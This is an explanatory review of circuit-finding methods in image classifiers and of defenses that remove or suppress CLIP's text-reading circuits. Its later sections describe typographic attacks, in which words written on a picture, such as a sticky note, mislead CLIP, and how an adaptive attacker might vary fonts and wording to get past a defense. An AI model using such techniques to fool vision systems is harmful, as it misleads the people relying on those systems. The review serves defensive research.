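The KL divergence between two probability distributions, P and Q, is zero when they are identical. If P gives "sports car" 0.9 and everything else 0.1, and Q gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37. Removing CLA's circuit changed the output more than removing circuits chosen by weights, at random, or by how much each neuron contributed to the car labels.

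A common objection to setting neurons to zero is that this value may never occur when the network runs normally. Using a banana avoids that problem, though it matters less in InceptionV1 than in many language models because InceptionV1's neurons are often at zero anyway. The test's drawback is that the KL divergence measures how much the output changed but not in what direction, so a network that had stopped recognizing cars could get the same score as one that had become confused.

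### Necessary but perhaps not sufficient

All these tests disable part of a network. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish them from tests that try to restore a behavior in a network where it is missing. Disabling neurons shows that they are necessary for the behavior, while restoring it shows that they are sufficient, and neither result implies the other.

A car neuron might respond only if a wheel neuron and a window neuron are both active. Removing the wheel neuron alone would stop it from responding, so a proposed circuit that left out the window neuron would pass a removal test perfectly. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They describe circuits as combinations of logic gates and show that the smallest set of connections whose removal does the most damage needs only one of each AND gate's input connections.

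If either of two wheel neurons is enough, removing one does nothing because the other takes over. A removal test therefore makes both look unimportant unless it removes them together. Such backups are common in language models, where they are known as the "Hydra effect", and they made up for about 70% of the loss in the study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite. Chen and colleagues call cases where either part is enough OR gates, and argue that methods which estimate the effect of removals from gradients miss them entirely. CLA's scores are such estimates, so CLA may leave out backups too. In CatFish, missed backups would show up as accuracy well above the guessing level.

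A direct test of sufficiency would switch off everything except the circuit. Rajaram and colleagues could have done this with their circuits for whole labels, but they report no such test. Andrade and Konkle (2025), in *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, did something similar with AlexNet, an older image classifier. For each of its 1,000 labels, they deleted the weights that contributed least until accuracy fell below a set limit. On average, they could delete 45.3% of the weights, leaving over half in the circuit, and keep 90.9% of the original accuracy on new pictures. This figure isn't directly comparable with CLA's, since it counts weights and covers the whole network, but it suggests that the neurons whose removal makes a network fail can be a small part of what the network needs to work.

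### Dependence on the example pictures

CLA might find a different circuit if it were given another 25 pictures of tabbies. Rajaram and colleagues checked that their circuits were stable when k changed, but didn't check whether they were stable when the pictures changed. The removal tests offer some reassurance, since circuits found on pairs of tabbies also worked on pictures of tabbies with other things, but they don't show that a second search would return the same neurons.

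Work on language models gives reason to check whether a circuit changes with the examples used to find it. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample and measures how much it varies from one sample to the next. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes a test with four samples of 1,000 examples each and a method, CEAP, that makes the resulting circuits more alike. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports that circuits in CLIP become more stable as the number of example pictures grows.

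Li and Subramani found that circuits made of individual neurons were fairly specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by about 27 to 29 percentage points more than removing another task's. But the neurons varied greatly between examples. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons in one example's circuit appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits. Removing these few recurring neurons still seriously hurt performance on most tasks. A circuit averaged over many examples can therefore pass a removal test while leaving out most of what the network uses on any one of them.

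However, two different circuits can both be right. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits looked different but did the same job. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

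Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to isolate the stable part of a circuit. They delete each example picture with probability p, run a circuit-finding method on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. They include a neuron in the final circuit if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, and exclude it if it is absent from more than that share. Otherwise they label the neuron undecided and also leave it out.

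Each decision comes with a guarantee that it will survive up to r changes to the set of pictures, where a change means adding, deleting or replacing one:

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

If someone adds r pictures, the random deletion removes all of them with probability $p^r$, and the run then turns out as it would have without them. The additions can therefore lower a neuron's share of the runs by at most $1-p^r$. A neuron that started above τ keeps its majority as long as $\tau-(1-p^r)$ is at least one half, which gives the formula. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.99, the fraction is 6.4, so r is 6. Six new pictures could lower a neuron's share from 99% to 52% at worst, while seven could lower it to 47%.

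But 52% is only a slim majority, far below 99%. Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit stays the same, but they prove only that most runs would still include the neuron. Someone who repeated the whole procedure on the changed pictures might find the neuron now undecided.

The main vision experiments also use milder settings, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which guarantee stability against a single change in a set of 50 pictures. Stronger guarantees require more pictures, because a run with p = 0.9 keeps only about five of the 50. With 1,000 pictures per class, the researchers could guarantee stability against 59 changes, and their circuits still did better than ordinary ones. By comparison, CLA used 25 pictures per concept on CatFish.

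To test the circuits, Anani and colleagues switched off all other neurons at four points in ResNet-101, an image classifier. On 100 ImageNet classes, the certified circuits kept 34% of the neurons and labeled 95% of the pictures correctly. The best ordinary circuits kept 70% of the neurons and labeled 83% correctly, while the full network labeled 78% correctly. For digital watches, the neurons that the method kept responded to watch faces and dials, and many of the neurons it left undecided responded to hands and wrists.

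The circuits' smaller size is easier to interpret than their higher accuracy. The researchers tested each circuit only on pictures from its own class, so a circuit that answered "digital watch" to everything would score 100% on pictures of digital watches. This may partly explain why the circuits beat the full network. They scored 98% even on ImageNet-O, whose pictures show objects that have no ImageNet label, so no answer can really be correct. Andrade and Konkle avoided this problem by subtracting false alarms. The ImageNet score also comes from the pictures used to find the circuits. On a vision transformer, a newer type of network, accuracy was within about two points of that of ordinary circuits.

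Anani and colleagues tested three simpler methods from the same family as CLA, but not CLA itself. These methods score each neuron separately and keep the top ones in each layer. The procedure works with any circuit-finding method, and it would not have to be slow with CLA, because a researcher could compute the scores for each picture once and reuse them in all 1,000 runs. CLA's search would be harder to deal with, because a small change in the scores can lead to a quite different circuit. The more often that happened, the more neurons the procedure would leave undecided.

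## Removing a circuit to protect CLIP from misleading text in images

If one circuit causes a model's mistakes, removing it should stop them. Rajaram and colleagues tried this on CLIP, which often labels a picture by the words written in it instead of by what it shows.

### Writing that changes the label

CLIP learned to match pictures with text by training on captioned pictures, and in doing so it also learned to read words within pictures. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cat that CLIP labels as a goose because the word "Goose" is written over it. Rajaram and colleagues use an example from Gabriel Goh and colleagues (2021), in which CLIP may label an apple as an iPod if someone tapes a paper with "iPod" written on it to the apple. Researchers call this a typographic attack, and someone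 can carry it out with a pen and a sticky note, without access to the model.

Torralba had already co-written two studies that offered a defense. One introduced MILAN (2022), a labeling tool that lets researchers find and switch off every neuron that appears to recognize text in ImageNet pictures. This method selects neurons by what they respond to, but in the CatFish tests, many neurons that responded strongly to a concept had little effect on the answer. Switching off some of the neurons it selects may therefore do nothing to stop the attack.

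In the other study, *Disentangling Visual and Written Concepts in CLIP* (2022), Joanna Materzyńska, Torralba and David Bau learned a projection (a matrix that keeps some directions in a space and discards others) to separate what a picture shows from what is written in it. Liu and colleagues say this work showed that the two can be separated, but did not locate the parts of the network that process the text. Rajaram and colleagues used CLA to look for those parts.

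### The traffic light test

The researchers had CLIP choose between two labels, "red traffic light" and "green traffic light". They collected three kinds of picture:

- photographs of red and green traffic lights from LAION-5B, a large collection of captioned images
- ImageNet pictures with one of the two phrases written on them in a random size, color and position
- photographs of traffic lights with the opposite color written on them, which are the attack

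They set aside 50 pictures for finding the circuit and 100 for testing it. The ImageNet pictures presumably isolate the text detector because they show varied subjects and have only the writing in common. Averaging CLA's scores over them should therefore favor neurons that respond to the writing.

The researchers tried pruning circuits of many widths (values of k), one at a time, from CLIP's layers 2, 3 and 4. In layer 3, pruning 6% of the edges raised accuracy on the attacked pictures from 3% to 87%.

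An accuracy of 3% means that the writing decided almost every answer. A model that used neither the writing nor the light would still get 50% by guessing, so the pruned model is better compared with guessing than with the original 3%. It beat guessing by 37 points, which shows that CLIP could still tell red from green.

With 100 test pictures, the 87% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. It may also be slightly too high if the researchers chose the layer and width using the same pictures, which the paper does not specify. The paper also does not report CLIP's accuracy on traffic lights without writing, so the remaining errors could come from the writing still influencing CLIP, damage from the pruning or ordinary mistakes.

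On their poster, Rajaram and colleagues conclude from differences between layers that CLIP combines text and image in a particular part of the network. This is weak evidence for such a general claim, because it comes from only three layers and one pair of labels.

### What circuit pruning removes

Circuit pruning goes through the circuit's layers in order. Besides setting the circuit's neurons to zero, it resets every other neuron in each layer to its clean activation. If $a_{\ell,c}$ is the clean activation of neuron c in layer ℓ, and $C_\ell$ is the set of circuit neurons in that layer, the new activation is

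$$\tilde a_{\ell,c}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } c\in C_\ell\\ a_{\ell,c} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The right-hand side does not depend on what happened in the previous layer. Suppose a text neuron in the circuit's first layer has an activation of 3, and a neuron outside the circuit in the next layer doubles it to 6. Setting the text neuron to zero would also bring the second neuron to zero, but circuit pruning then resets the second neuron to 6, which undoes the effect of the first removal.

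The same happens at every layer up to the circuit's last. If everything the network computes afterward passes through that last layer, the output is the same as if the researchers had zeroed only the circuit neurons there. The earlier layers then matter only because they influence which neurons CLA selects in the last one. So the traffic light result is evidence that CLA picked a good set of neurons in one layer, but only weak evidence that it traced the path by which CLIP reads.

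This argument may not hold for CLIP, whose circuit contains residual connections, which carry activations around part of the network and add them back in later. Unless the researchers intervened only after each of these additions, changes made earlier could still reach the output by bypassing the layers they intervened on.

The circuit may also be larger than "6% of the edges" suggests. Two successive layers with N neurons each have N² possible connections, and a circuit with k neurons in each contains k² of them. If an edge counts as pruned only when both its ends are in the circuit, then

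$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^2=0.06,\qquad \frac{k}{N}\approx 0.24$$

If an edge counts only when both ends are in the circuit, the circuit would contain about 24% of the neurons in each layer, and setting them to zero would silence about 24% of the connections leaving the last layer. If an edge counts when either end is in the circuit, the share of neurons is only about 3%. The poster describes the circuits as "dense", with a set number of neurons per layer, which fits 24% better but doesn't settle the question. The published pseudocode supports the reduction to one layer but doesn't define how to count edges. Both points need checking against the released code.

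### How far the result reaches

Rajaram and colleagues call their interventions "minimally destructive" to the model's performance, but they do not report the pruned model's accuracy on ordinary pictures. This omission matters more if they pruned a quarter of a layer than if they pruned a thirtieth.

They also don't compare CLA with other ways of choosing neurons in CLIP, though they did for CatFish. Random removal can weaken a typographic attack by luck. Liu and colleagues switched off 20 random sets of attention heads in each of five CLIP models. The average effect on attacked pictures ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 7.9, depending on the model, but every model had at least one random set that gained more than 11. Random sets also did more damage on ordinary pictures, where the average loss was between 3.9 and 11.6 points. A fair test of CLA would need measurements on both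 attacked and ordinary pictures.

The test was also narrow because it used only two labels. The attack used the same phrases as the ImageNet pictures, so the circuit may consist of neurons for "red", "green" and "traffic light". Removing it might not stop CLIP from reading other words, such as "iPod". The researchers did not test an attacker who knows about the defense and changes the writing to get around it.

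The paper's abstract states that editing circuits can defend "large pretrained models from adversarial attacks", but the experiment supports this only for misleading text in images, and only for CLIP. Many researchers use "adversarial attacks" to mean tiny pixel changes, calculated to fool a model and often invisible to people. Removing a text detector gives no obvious protection against those, and the paper doesn't test any.

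### Later defenses

Later work filled several of these gaps, using versions of CLIP built as vision transformers. These models divide an image into patches and keep a list of numbers for each patch, plus one list, called the class token, for the whole image. Attention heads carry information from the patches to the class token, which CLIP compares with the labels.

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) first looked for where information about the writing enters the class token. They trained simple classifiers to predict the written word from the class token at each layer. The classifiers did poorly in the early layers, improved sharply in the second half of the network and were more than 99% accurate at the end. Information about the object built up gradually instead.

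To find the heads responsible, the researchers added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention to the patches went to the text. They ranked the heads by this share and, starting with the highest, switched off a head's contribution to the class token whenever this improved accuracy on pictures with misleading text. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary pictures had fallen by one percentage point, or when switching off ten heads in a row had not helped. In total, they switched off the contributions of between 4.5% and 10.1% of the heads, depending on the model.

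The defense's largest accuracy gain on pictures with misleading text from ImageNet-100, a set with 100 labels, was 22.06 points, from 46.70% to 68.76%. The same model lost 0.66 points on ordinary ImageNet-100 pictures. Losses were sometimes larger on other tasks, and one model lost 1.74 points at telling aircraft apart. Hufe and colleagues also tested a version of CLIP that classifies skin lesions. Misleading text lowered its accuracy on one set of melanoma pictures from 84.1% to 62.1%, and the defense raised it back to 81.4%.

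Dyslexify needs labeled pictures to decide which heads to remove. Liu and colleagues avoid this by training a transcoder that breaks each head's output into features. For each feature, they collect the pictures that activate it most and measure how similar those pictures are to one another, which they call the Clarity Score. The pictures for a Siamese cat feature are similar, while those for a feature that responds to a piece of writing may show a camera, a book and a shop front. Heads whose features are activated by dissimilar pictures are likely to be the ones that process text. The researchers use the score to pick out these heads, then move all of the class token's attention in them away from the patches.

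They also tested a version with a gate, which suppresses a head only when its output is unusually large compared with its output on pictures without text. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five CLIP models. The sticky-note pictures come from Materzyńska and colleagues. An image-editing model made the last set by adding things like neon signs and billboards.

| Defense | Ordinary pictures | Sticky notes | Neon signs, billboards etc. |
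|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 45.6 | 57.7 |
| Hufe and colleagues | 81.3 | 63.7 | 71.4 |
| Liu and colleagues, without gate | 80.5 | 82.4 | 75.3 |
| Liu and colleagues, with gate | 81.4 | 76.8 | 74.8 |

The 46.9-point improvement in the abstract comes from one model on the sticky-note pictures, where the average gain was 36.8 points. The loss of up to 1% is an average, and the largest model lost 3.3 points on ordinary pictures. The gate reduced that loss to 0.4 points. On another set of only 110 attacked pictures, Dyslexify and the ungated Clarity Score method tied at 70.9%, so the advantage does not hold on every set.

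*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) comes closer to testing a path. Its method, Vi-CD, searches for the connections between attention heads and MLP blocks that carry an attack. For 13 attack words, the researchers compared pictures with and without the word and recorded how each part of the circuit changed. The average change gives a direction, v. When a new picture produces an activation h, they subtract the part that points along v:

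$$h'=h-\alpha\,\max(0,c)\,v,\qquad c=\frac{h\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

The user sets the strength, α. If v is (1, 0), h is (3, 2) and α is 1, the result is (0, 2). This removes the part of the activation associated with the writing and keeps the rest, whereas circuit pruning would set both numbers to zero.

With large text, removing the circuit cut the share of pictures that received the written label from 39.1% to 2.8%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 57.0% to 55.8%. Defending against text in a frame-like border lowered that accuracy more, by 7.2 points. Removing random circuits of the same size did not give the same protection, a kind of control that the traffic light test lacked. But success on 13 chosen words does not show how well the defense would handle others.

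The researchers also found that intervening in early layers was enough to weaken the attack. This seems to conflict with Dyslexify's evidence that the written word appears late, but both findings can be right. Hufe and colleagues applied their classifiers only to the class token, and the network may process the writing in the patches well before an attention head carries it there.

These results can't be ranked against CLA's gain of 84 points. A gain that large was possible only because CLIP started at 3%, and more than half of it could have come from random guessing between two labels, whereas guessing among 100 labels would give 1%. The studies also use different models, and Vi-CD's main figure is the success rate of the attack, which can fall without accuracy fully recovering. In the large-text test, accuracy on attacked pictures rose from 34.7% to only 50.0%, although the model now rarely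 chose the written label. Results may not be comparable even on a shared benchmark. On the sticky-note pictures, the smallest undefended model scores about 54% in Hufe and colleagues' tests and 46% in Liu and colleagues'.

### The cost of not reading

A model that ignores text to avoid being misled also loses the useful information in it. Hufe and colleagues measured this loss on a test in which CLIP picks the word shown in a picture from a list. Their defense lowered accuracy by 8 to 30 points, and they advise against using the altered models where reading is useful. The defense is therefore worth using for classifying skin lesions but not for sorting products by their packaging.

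Liu and colleagues did not measure how much of CLIP's ability to read text is lost. Their gate protects accuracy on pictures without text, but it responds to the presence of writing and cannot distinguish accurate labels from false ones. In the smallest model, scrambled letters produced nearly the same ranking of heads as real words, which suggests that the heads respond more to the look of writing than to its meaning. Changing the font or wording may therefore not defeat the defense, but Liu and colleagues think that handwriting, heavy distortion or very faint text might.

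Neither group tested attacks designed to get around its defense. Hufe and colleagues consider such a test infeasible because an attacker can't use gradients to optimize written text. But a test without gradients seems possible, since an attacker could try many fonts, positions and wordings and keep whatever works.

Removing the heads that write to the class token may also do little to protect chatbots that accept pictures, because many of these chatbots pass the patches straight to a language model. When Liu and colleagues adapted their method to such systems, it slightly improved Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL but did not significantly improve InternVL3.5.

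Hufe and colleagues also tested a simpler defense that doesn't change the model. They ran a text detector on each picture and blurred any text it found. On ImageNet-100 pictures with misleading text added, blurring gave higher accuracy than Dyslexify for all five models, by up to 10.8 points. It changed accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than 0.3 points. The detector has to run on every picture, while Dyslexify alters the model once and adds no computation afterward. But a user can turn the blurring off when the text matters, which makes it hard to justify removing a circuit on practical grounds alone.

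*Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes a model that offers a similar choice. The user tells the image encoder in words whether to attend to text in an image or ignore it. Ordinary models scored 48.31% on ImageNet pictures with a false label pasted in the middle, and instructing the new model to ignore text made it more robust. It can still read text when asked, but the user has to know which pictures need to be read.
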